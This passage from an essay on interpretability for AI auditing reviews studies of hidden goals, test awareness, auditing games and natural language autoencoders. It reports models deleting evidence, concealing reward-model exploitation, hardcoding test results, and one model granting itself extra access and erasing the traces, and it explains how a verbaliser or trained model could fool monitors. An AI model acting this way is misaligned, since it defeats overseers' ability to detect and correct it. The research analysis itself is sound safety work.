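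This is possible because a few features do most of the work. Each feature's frequency in this experiment was a random value between 10⁻⁵·⁵ and 10⁻¹·², spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The commonest 8% of features cover the top 0.34 of those 4.3 powers of ten, and their share of all activity is about

1 − 10^(−0.34) ≈ 54%

A sparse autoencoder can therefore score well while missing nearly every rare feature, including any that a deceptive model uses only rarely.

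### Trying a method where there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. This can happen because a scan measures many places at once. If researchers test 1,000 places that contain only noise and accept any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, they should expect about 50 false positives.

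*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI research. Probes, sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, as saliency maps did in Kim's experiments. In its own demonstration, a probe on a language model with random weights classified film reviews as positive or negative with better than chance accuracy. This was possible without the model having learned anything about films, because a random network still passes on some information about which words it received, and words like "awful" are strong clues to whether a review is positive or negative.

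*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary language models with ones trained on copies with randomised weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which words in a text would activate the feature. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced the input words with noise, so the scores probably depended heavily on structure in the text.

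However, features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words, which makes them easy to describe accurately. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect of more abstract concepts. The usual score did not reflect this difference, which matters far more to an auditor than how easy a feature is to describe.

Korznikov and colleagues also weakened the sparse autoencoder instead of the model. They fixed parts of it at random values, or kept them close to random starting values, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 when used as probes, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model. Calling the versions "random" is an overstatement for the one that stayed close to its starting values, since each feature's direction could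 turn by up to 37 degrees during training. Even so, anyone who reports a score of 0.90 should also report the score of a largely random version.

Comparing a trained network with a random one tests some claims better than others. If a probe finds a concept in the trained network but not the random one, training put the concept there, but the model may not use it. For a finer comparison, researchers can randomise one block of layers at a time or run the method on copies of the model saved partway through training.

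### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the missing misbehaviour

Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised a problem that interpretability researchers could have helped with. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes 100 staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% it remarked that the situation looked like a test. Its perfect score might therefore reflect either a general tendency to behave well or its recognition of the tests. According to Fortune (2025), the outside tester Apollo Research could not rule out that this recognition partly explained the low rates of deception it measured.

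Anthropic's researchers picked 14 directions in the activations that might represent the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They made the other four by comparing prompts, for instance by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from each direction as it worked through the scenarios. In every case, the model mentioned tests less often. It misbehaved in 0–5% of the scenarios with most directions, and in 8–9% with the most effective ones.

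In one scenario, Claude plays a company's AI system that has been passing the company's techniques to students. A compliance check is coming, and the system could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Claude normally refused to delete anything. After the researchers suppressed the difference between "undergoing testing" and "having a conversation", it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal answer hadn't mentioned a test, so an unstated suspicion that it was being tested may have contributed to the refusal.

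The researchers' most important control was to steer the model with ten random sparse autoencoder features at the same strength. The model never misbehaved, so it's unlikely that just any disturbance of that size would have produced the result. But a direction can represent more than its label suggests. If one of the 14 also represented ethical caution, suppressing it would make the model less careful as well as less suspicious. Anthropic considers this unlikely but can't rule it out, and also mentions that steering may simply have made the model reason less well. A further control would be to suppress the same directions in situations the model already believes are real. If the model misbehaved more there too, the suppression would be doing something other than removing suspicion.

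The rise from 0 to 8% is good evidence that the original score was partly due to the model's suspicion. It does not estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use, because 8–9% was the largest effect among the 14 directions, and the researchers chose the steering strength to make effects as visible as possible without garbling the output. The effect also depended on the scenario. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few per cent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and stayed at zero in a set about financial crime.

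Anthropic notes that the steered model still behaved better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the original 100 scenarios and over 40% of those about research sabotage. This suggests a real improvement. Steering both models would have been fairer, since the older one may also have behaved better when it suspected a test.

Nanda's team cites this case as an example of the research it wants, because the researchers started from a problem that had to be solved before a release. Directions from simple pairs of prompts worked about as well as sparse autoencoder features, which had taken years of work. The problem remained in 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models and that its activations largely distinguished tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been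 modest.

### Auditing games and the simple methods to beat

In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden goal in a model and others try to find it, so there is a known right answer, which there wasn't for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the networks that grade a model's answers during training, even where this didn't serve the user, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

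The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found its hidden goal, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams inspected sparse autoencoder features, searched the training data and elicited behavior that revealed the goal. This was encouraging for interpretability because the investigators didn't know the goal beforehand. But with one model and four teams, it is hard to tell how much the features contributed beyond the training data.

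People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising only the work of Anthropic's researchers. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined a model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and it won if any guess was right.

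The success rate with ordinary chat was 35.5%. The best addition was a second AI that wrote many texts for the model to continue outside the usual chat format, which raised success to 58.0%. No tool that used the model's internals did as well. Those tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but slightly lowered it on models trained more strongly against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

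Sparse autoencoders had one notable success here, on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts by chat, in eight with the autoencoder features, and in 15 with the second AI's pieces of text. A claim based only on the first two results would be misleading. Researchers need to compare every new method with the best simple alternative as well as with using no tool.

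If a model would describe its hidden rule when asked, a tool may seem to reveal the rule only because its output leads the investigator to ask. To address this difficulty, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules that used up to four of ten facts. For example, a model might break a safety policy only when oversight is low and logging is off. A third of the models learned to explain their rule honestly, a third learned to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation. An AI system then saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with a tool's output, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

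| What the AI had besides ten decisions | No explanation | Honest explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Best gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model to explain its decision worked best when the model was honest but was slightly harmful when it wasn't. Gradient methods, which estimate how much each part of the input influences the decision, helped whether or not the explanation was true. The other tools mostly detected which facts the input mentioned, rather than which ones the decision depended on.

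Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let I be the information that its output gives about a new decision, beyond what the examples, the new case and the model's explanation already give. Then

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

where I is in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. A tool that adds 0.02 nats can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. A tool that only repeats what the model would have said anyway adds nothing.

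### How a proxy comes apart from its goal

A detector that recognises thoughts like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test made of such cases and still miss a model that deceives more subtly. Nanda's team recommends that researchers keep asking how their task could differ from the goal, and change the task when success on it no longer indicates progress toward the goal.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran into this problem while building their tools. Full investigations were expensive, so they improved each tool by checking whether its output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder's output for this model included features for competitive programming problems, which was useful evidence, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and never found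 the cheating. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might have used the evidence, so the result partly reflects that model's limits.

AI agents have made it much cheaper to tune a method to a test. Zhong and colleagues had an agent try 78 variations of a method in about 25 hours, for roughly $600. The agent developed them on models that decided whether to buy a car, and the researchers then tested the best version on other kinds of decision. It was 82.7% accurate on the car decisions and 80.6% on the others, in each case only one or two points above the best existing method. Most of this small gain carried over, which the researchers could tell only because they had held some tasks back. For a method meant to catch deception, the held-back tasks should include different kinds of deception, not just new examples of the same kind.

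A proxy can also fail because the models change. Anthropic's staged scenarios measured misbehaviour reasonably well in models that took them seriously, but less well once a model could tell they were staged. Even if a model suspects nothing, 100 scenarios may be too few, because a model with a true failure rate of about 3% could behave well in all of them.

### Whether planted goals resemble natural ones

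Nanda's team is wary of models with planted behaviours, because researchers may study artefacts of how the behaviour was planted. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the planting method matters in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave small language models harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods for each quirk. They adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed a given quirk about equally often.

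They then tried activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations. On average, the oracles identified the quirk 41% of the time. That fell to about 11% when the researchers had instead worked the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a real fault might arise, and to 16% when the model had learned the quirk from another model's answers. These results came from comparing each model with a version that lacked the quirk, which developers often don't have for a frontier model. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every method on models trained in several ways.

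Planting can also make a goal harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 of the models that Zhong and colleagues had trained to answer with a single "yes" or "no". The training had damaged the models. Their conversation scored 86% as well as the original model's, and their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original model's. Wang and colleagues then trained new models on the same rules by a gentler method. The logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model into the words the model would produce if it stopped there, improved most at revealing the rule in the models that had regained the most general ability. Damage to the models may therefore explain some of the poor results in the original experiment.

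As a partial remedy, they suggest moving a model's weights some of the way back towards the original:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_planted

The planted behaviour is at full strength when q = 1 and absent when q = 0. Researchers can look for an intermediate value at which the model still shows the behaviour but otherwise acts normally.

A different approach is to explain odd things an unmodified model already does. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour and test possible causes by editing the prompt. Gemma 3 gave the wrong output range for a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the two inputs a and b, the error appeared in one of 30. The model had apparently inferred the range from the input names instead of the arithmetic.

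The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into a test for interpretability tools. An AI system read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. It could also consult activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features or a method that translates activations into text. None of the three improved its predictions on either of the two models. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to make each tool more useful.

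Karvonen and colleagues convincingly explain why similar tools do well in auditing games. A planted quirk often appears in the activations as a concept unrelated to the context, such as a secret word that nobody has mentioned, so an investigator can succeed by looking for whatever is out of place. In the Gemma case, the cause was visible in the prompt, and the difficulty was recognizing it as the cause. The tools usually reported both the cause and the behaviour but almost never the connection between them.

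A hidden goal that arises naturally might resemble either case. If it is active in unrelated conversations, it should be out of place there, as a planted quirk is. If it becomes active only when a real opportunity arises, the activations may contain little more than an accurate description of that opportunity, and current tools would probably not reveal what the model was going to do about it.

The test has limits. The predictor could read the model's internals but not change them, which excluded steering, the technique that had worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The questions also don't require a tool, because anyone who can run the model can try an edit and see what it does. Karvonen and colleagues chose these questions because the answers are known. They regard failure on them as a bad sign for questions that no edit to the prompt can cleanly settle, such as whether a model behaved well because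 it silently suspected it was being tested.

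## Worked assessment of a method that translates activations into text

Natural language autoencoders turn a model's activations into English. Anthropic introduced them in May 2026, after using them to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. The earlier figures on Claude's unspoken suspicion of being tested came from this method. It suits a worked assessment because Anthropic published a lot of detail about it and outsiders have tested it on open models, with less favourable results than Anthropic's.

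### How the method works

An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. In a sparse autoencoder, the code is a list of feature strengths. In this method, it is English text of up to about 500 tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

The method uses two networks, both of which start as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the procedure:

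1. Run the model on some text and record its activation h at one token and one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. Put h into a fixed prompt, in the place where a word would normally go. A network called the verbaliser reads the prompt and writes a description, z, in four or five short passages.
3. Give z alone to the other network, the reconstructor, which outputs an estimate of h.
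4. Adjust both networks to make the estimate closer to h.

Training minimises

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖², with z written by V(h)

where V is the verbaliser, R is the reconstructor and E is the average over many activations. The researchers scale activations to length 1, so the error depends only on the angle between h and the estimate. For h = (0.6, 0.8) and an estimate of (0.8, 0.6), it is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

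The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because it samples its words, and the reconstruction error can't be backpropagated through sampling. In the open-model version, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

L does not depend on whether the text z is true or whether a person can read it, because only the reconstructor has to use z. If the two networks learned a code in which "a story about sailing" stood for a legal contract, the error would be just as low. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved.

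Two additions keep the descriptions in English. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers train both networks on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking at the end of a passage. They then penalise the verbaliser for moving far from what it learned from these summaries. The descriptions therefore start out as Claude's guesses, made without seeing any activations.

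### What Anthropic found

Researchers measure reconstruction by the share of variance explained,

1 − L / L₀

where L₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. If L₀ is 0.50 and L is 0.15, the score is 0.70. The initial training on summaries gives 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models.

The descriptions also became more informative on five tasks with known answers, though some gains were small. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder, for example, went from 83% to 86% on one classification task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five, so these tasks can show progress during training but not that the method is needed.

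The audit of Opus 4.6 is more persuasive because it produced hypotheses the researchers could check in other ways. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it, which led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data and left the answers untranslated. They searched the training data and found such examples.

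In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions of its activations suggested that Claude had worked out the sum beforehand and used its own answer, and circuit tracing supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where Claude gave the answer, so they concluded that it had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

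The researchers also edited descriptions to test whether Claude's behaviour would change accordingly. For the couplet about a rabbit, they replaced the words about rabbits with words about mice, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to Claude's activations. This worked about half the time. In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made odd numbers much more common than steering with a random vector did. However, the original behaviour was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

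Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) prefer a weaker reading, that the edit acts like an extra line in the prompt. The experiment shows that the altered state affects the choice, but the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

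A similar doubt applies to the results on test awareness. The researchers read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted, and in seven of those 10, Claude's output never expressed any suspicion. The rate rose when the researchers steered Claude towards believing it was in a test, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would respond in the same way. The method clearly measures something connected with tests, but these experiments don't establish that it is a belief.

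Anthropic also repeated its auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits known errors in reward models and conceals this. An AI auditor without access to the training data found the hidden motive 12–15% of the time when it had the autoencoder. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

The descriptions contain many false claims. On ordinary text, about 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about the general theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims naming a person or thing and 24% of claims about finer details. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records might name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true, so Anthropic reads the descriptions for recurring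 themes and looks for other evidence before trusting them.

### If every description were true

If the method succeeded completely, it would describe any activation accurately and fully, which would help greatly with eliciting latent knowledge. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides a small demonstration. The small open model Qwen3-8B was asked to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language, with each question worded in 32 ways. For almost every wording, Qwen did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. Its activations evidently contained information that was missing from its direct answers.

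Perfect descriptions would help less with deceptive alignment, because Hubinger's objection would still apply. A deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when someone looks. The Haiku variant offers some hope, since descriptions of its activations sometimes mentioned its motive when it was asked general questions such as "What is your hidden goal?" But that question might itself have prompted the model to think about the motive. Perfect descriptions also wouldn't show developers how to aim a very capable system. Editing a description changes an activation during a single response and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

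The method therefore passes this test for latent knowledge and ongoing deception, but fails it for directing a system. It would also pass for dormant deception if its descriptions reliably revealed a hidden goal in conversations unrelated to that goal.

### A verbaliser that misleads its readers

A verbaliser could mislead people without losing any reconstruction score. Let π be a rule that swaps "honest" and "deceptive" wherever they occur. Apply π to everything the verbaliser writes, and have the reconstructor undo the swap before it reads. Then

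R(π⁻¹(π(z))) = R(z)

so every reconstruction is exactly as good as before, and a human reader gets the opposite message. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves the general version, which is that no reconstruction score, however high, can certify what a reader learns from the text.

Such a swap is unlikely in practice, because training starts from words used in their normal senses and penalises large departures. Denamganaï also tested for private codes by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never trained with the verbaliser. The replacement did no worse for a Qwen model, but for a Gemma model the original did better on some comparisons, which suggests a partly private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that paraphrasing Claude's descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. That is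 good evidence against messages hidden in the exact wording, but translation could fail to reveal a consistent swap of two concepts.

The verbaliser can also mislead without using a code, which is worse. An honest model and a deceptive one could read the same document and have activations that differ only slightly. A good description of the document would then be enough to rebuild most of either activation. If the difference in intentions accounts for 0.1% of the variance, describing it correctly raises the score from 0.700 to at most 0.701. The verbaliser could therefore write "the assistant wants to help" in both cases and score almost as well. This is close to the Alignment Research Center's human simulator, since the verbaliser begins by imitating guesses from someone who saw only the document.

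Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying an activation from describing it. A library's shelf mark, for example, identifies one book without describing its plot. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which researchers started an autoencoder from deliberately implausible summaries. The autoencoder reached nearly the same reconstruction score as a normal one, but made only about a tenth as many plausible claims.

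The verbaliser also starts as a copy of the model under suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope that the reward for reconstruction makes the copy report honestly even if the original wouldn't. The Haiku variant had learned to conceal its motive, and its copy sometimes revealed that motive. But the reward favours honesty only where honesty improves reconstruction.

In theory, the method fails in the worst case, as an ordinary probe does. A different training objective might change this by rewarding descriptions that help an independent reader tell a true account of the activation from closely matched false ones. This would require someone to supply true accounts of what happens inside the model.

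### Concepts that have no words

The method is easier to adapt to new models than most interpretability methods. Nobody has to label features, and the verbaliser is built from the new model itself. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder trained for one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss of explained variance.

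The method is limited by what English can express. A few hundred words can convey a good deal about the Korean concept of *jeong*, because a Korean speaker can explain it to a foreigner. For a concept that no human has, the verbaliser might give a loose description, substitute the nearest familiar idea or leave it out, and the reader couldn't tell which had happened. The model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a planted behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to state the trigger even when other tools can detect it.

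If a growing share of concepts can't be put into words, reconstruction scores should fall for descriptions of the same length. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder scored lower than those for two smaller Claude models throughout training. But the three had different training budgets, so the lower score may not be evidence of more wordless concepts, and the Opus 4.6 autoencoder did best on four of the five tasks.

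We may also learn little about large models from experiments on small ones. Claude Opus 4.8 inferred Bazzani and Mossing's three attributes from the text much more accurately than Qwen did, so descriptions of activations had less to add. The latent information in a stronger model will concern harder questions, and researchers will have more trouble finding the right answers.

The method does well on the practical side of this test, but its performance on unfamiliar concepts is unknown. Researchers could test this by training a language model on an invented game, with useful concepts that no human text describes, and checking whether the method's descriptions help people predict the model's moves. If they did, the worry about describing activations in English would be much less serious.

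### What reconstruction leaves out

A reconstruction score doesn't reveal which facts are missing. Denamganaï measured this more directly, using 96 real conversations for one model and 93 for another. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and several false ones that altered one or two claims. An AI judge then ranked the accounts using only the autoencoder's description. The score was

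gain = (s − f) / (1 − f)

where s is the judge's result and f is its result with descriptions shuffled between conversations. If f is 40% and s is 47%, the gain is about 12%.

| Evidence the judge read | Gain |
|---|---|
| Description of a Qwen2.5-7B activation | 12% |
| Description of a Gemma-3-12B activation | about 25% |
| The conversation itself | 92–100% |

The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58–74% for Qwen. One would expect this from a method trained to identify activations.

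We can read a conversation without an interpretability tool, so Denamganaï also tested whether the method could reveal if a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which the transcript doesn't settle. Rerunning the model without the hint showed whether it had. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in both models' activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors reading them recovered little information about its influence.

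Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B and found that neither longer training nor a better design helped. They suggested that activations may contain little information about what a model would otherwise have done. That is less likely as a general explanation because Denamganaï's probe found this information in the activations of two models, even though the text omitted it. However, the two studies used different models and questions.

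More training can make such omissions worse. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs of 500 steps. All their measures improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about how the model was solving a maths problem. They suggest that training may replace details useful to an auditor with details that help the reconstructor more.

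The results also depend on the choice of layer. In the auditing game, an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the Haiku variant produced references to reward models, but one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through did not. Bazzani and Mossing built a version that reads 28 layers of Qwen at once, and it was better at revealing secret words that appeared most clearly in early layers.

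Auditors have to skip most tokens, because describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens of text. If a thought is present at 1% of the tokens, a random sample of 50 misses it with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Something like this happened in Anthropic's blackmail scenario, where Claude voiced suspicion of a test more often than the sampled descriptions showed it. Averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens takes less compute than describing each one. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, averaging helped to detect made-up information that ran over a long passage, but it diluted brief signals.

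An alarming description can be a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is very weak evidence that a model is safe. It would be stronger evidence if researchers planted many kinds of hidden reasoning in models, including brief and rare ones, and the method missed few of them.

### What training on the descriptions might do

There seems to be no published experiment in which developers trained a model to produce reassuring descriptions. The method is too slow to run on every token during training, which gives some protection against developers doing this.

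Bazzani and Mossing trained the verbaliser with an AI judge that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged, since a vague claim is harder to get wrong. Using the reward only for 50 extra steps at the end made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, with little harm except lower sensitivity to concepts the researchers had injected. But the judge could check only claims about the text, so it could not correct claims about what the model is thinking, which matter more to an auditor.

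Training pressure on the model under study would be more dangerous. Cundy and Gleave's models learned to lie in ways that a probe missed, and a verbaliser gives a model more ways to evade detection because so much information can be lost in translating activations into text. If developers also refitted the verbaliser during training, it might learn to describe good and bad intentions with the same harmless phrases.

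Until someone tests this, developers should assume that the descriptions will become unreliable if they are part of the reward. Anthropic's use of them to find the faulty Russian examples was much safer, because it fixed the data and did not reward the model based on the descriptions. A fair trial would repeat Cundy and Gleave's experiment with descriptions in place of the probe's scores, and check independently whether the model's answers were true. If the model lied less and the descriptions still exposed the remaining lies, this judgement would be too harsh.

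### How much the experiments say about later models

The auditing game is a fairly good proxy task, because the model conceals its motive and the method can be compared with the auditor's other tools, but a success rate of 13% is low. Ten independent audits would have about a 75% chance of finding the motive at least once. They would also produce eight or nine wrong reports, so the auditor would need another way to recognise a correct one.

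A simple method, searching the pretraining documents, also beat the autoencoder in one version of the game. The documents included invented papers about reward-model errors, so auditors who searched for "reward model" found the answer almost immediately, and the autoencoder's descriptions added nothing. An outside auditor would rarely have access to the pretraining documents, and if a goal arises on its own, there may be no document that describes it.

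A goal planted through documents may also be unusually easy to put into words. This method was among those that did not help in Karvonen and colleagues' test on natural behaviour. The Russian answers are a counterexample, because nobody planted that fault. But Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and had no comparison group of researchers investigating the same faults without the descriptions.

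The evidence justifies using the method to suggest hypotheses about today's models, but it is not yet good evidence of how the method would work on a much more capable model with a goal of its own. We would learn more from a controlled comparison on naturally occurring faults, with tools assigned to investigators at random, than from another test on a model with a planted goal.

### Activation oracles, introspection adapters and the Jacobian lens

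Developers train an activation oracle on questions with known answers, such as questions about the contents of a hidden system prompt. An auditor who knows what to ask can then question it directly, for example, "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" But the oracle can also guess a plausible answer from the question itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question moved their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. In Denamganaï's comparison of true and false accounts, an oracle's answers gave the judge a gain of 19%, so the difficulty is not limited to autoencoders.

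Introspection adapters get a model to report what it learned during fine-tuning. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made many versions of a model, each with a different planted behaviour. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, that makes every version report its own behaviour. When the adapter is added to a version with an unknown behaviour, that version produces a similar report. The adapter achieved the best results so far on AuditBench, and worked on models that had learned their behaviours in very different ways. It may be strengthening an existing ability, because models sometimes report their planted behaviours without it. Anthropic found that, before any training to prevent this, AuditBench models did so on about 9% of prompts if they had learned from transcripts and 51% if they had learned from documents.

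The Jacobian lens is the simplest of the three. A Jacobian records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages Jacobians over many positions in text to produce one fixed linear map per layer, which is used to read out the concepts in an activation as words. Because some positions add a lot of noise, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduce an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. It revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

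| Method | What complete success would give | How a worst-case model could defeat it | Concepts without words | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | True answers to any question about an activation | The oracle learns what the questioner would believe | Nobody knows what to ask | Whatever nobody asks about |
| Introspection adapter | A true report of what fine-tuning taught | A natural goal doesn't resemble the planted ones | The model must still express them | Goals from before fine-tuning, and passing thoughts |
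| Jacobian lens | The concepts active at each layer | It stores the important information where a linear map misses it | It offers only the nearest words | How the concepts relate to each other |

The Jacobian lens has the advantage of being a fixed linear map, which leaves much less room for made-up details than a language model does. Someone still has to turn its list of words into an explanation, and "test", "delete" and "hide" could fit several. Introspection adapters address what a model has learned to do, so they might catch a dormant behaviour that no single activation reveals. All three methods are as untested as the autoencoder for training a model on their readings, and a model could probably learn to produce whatever readings the training rewards.

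### Using such tools as monitors

By December 2026 Anthropic was basing production monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Demand for them is growing, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

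Audits before release are an easier use, because people have time to follow up. Bazzani and Mossing describe an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that gave itself extra access to a system and then removed the evidence. Text from natural language autoencoders described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. The actions were already visible, and the descriptions helped to interpret them.

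In the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it for test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the tools' readings connected the awareness to something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, since Anthropic had made a rough estimate of this kind for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 43% figure is also subject to errors by the tools, the investigator and the judge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using their own measure of awareness only to compare models or conditions, not as an absolute level, and the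 same caution seems sensible here.

False alarms matter more in production, where serious misconduct should be rare. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' measure of test awareness flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were about designing tests. If a misconduct monitor had the same 4% false alarm rate and checked a million conversations, of which 100 were bad, it would raise about 40,000 false alarms to catch at most 100 real cases. A second check could remove most of the false alarms but could not recover the cases the monitor missed, and nobody has published a miss rate for real misconduct.

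## Choosing among methods before the evidence is in

Natural language autoencoders did well on some of the tests and badly on others. Most methods have a similarly mixed record, so a funder or researcher has to choose between methods with different weaknesses. Often the choice is between a method that would solve a core problem if it worked, but probably won't, and one that will probably work but would reduce the danger only slightly.

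### Ngo and DeepMind on breakthroughs

A theory of change is an advance account of how a piece of work will lead to the result people want. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used such accounts to explain why it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Richard Ngo objected in the comments that this way of thinking steers researchers away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity.

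He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how mechanics or evolution would change the world, then to imagine them doing so before they had the theory and considering only plans they expected to work within ten years. Other defenders of basic research have similarly argued that if only practical results counted, Darwin would have received no credit until breeders used his ideas, and Einstein none until the atomic bomb.

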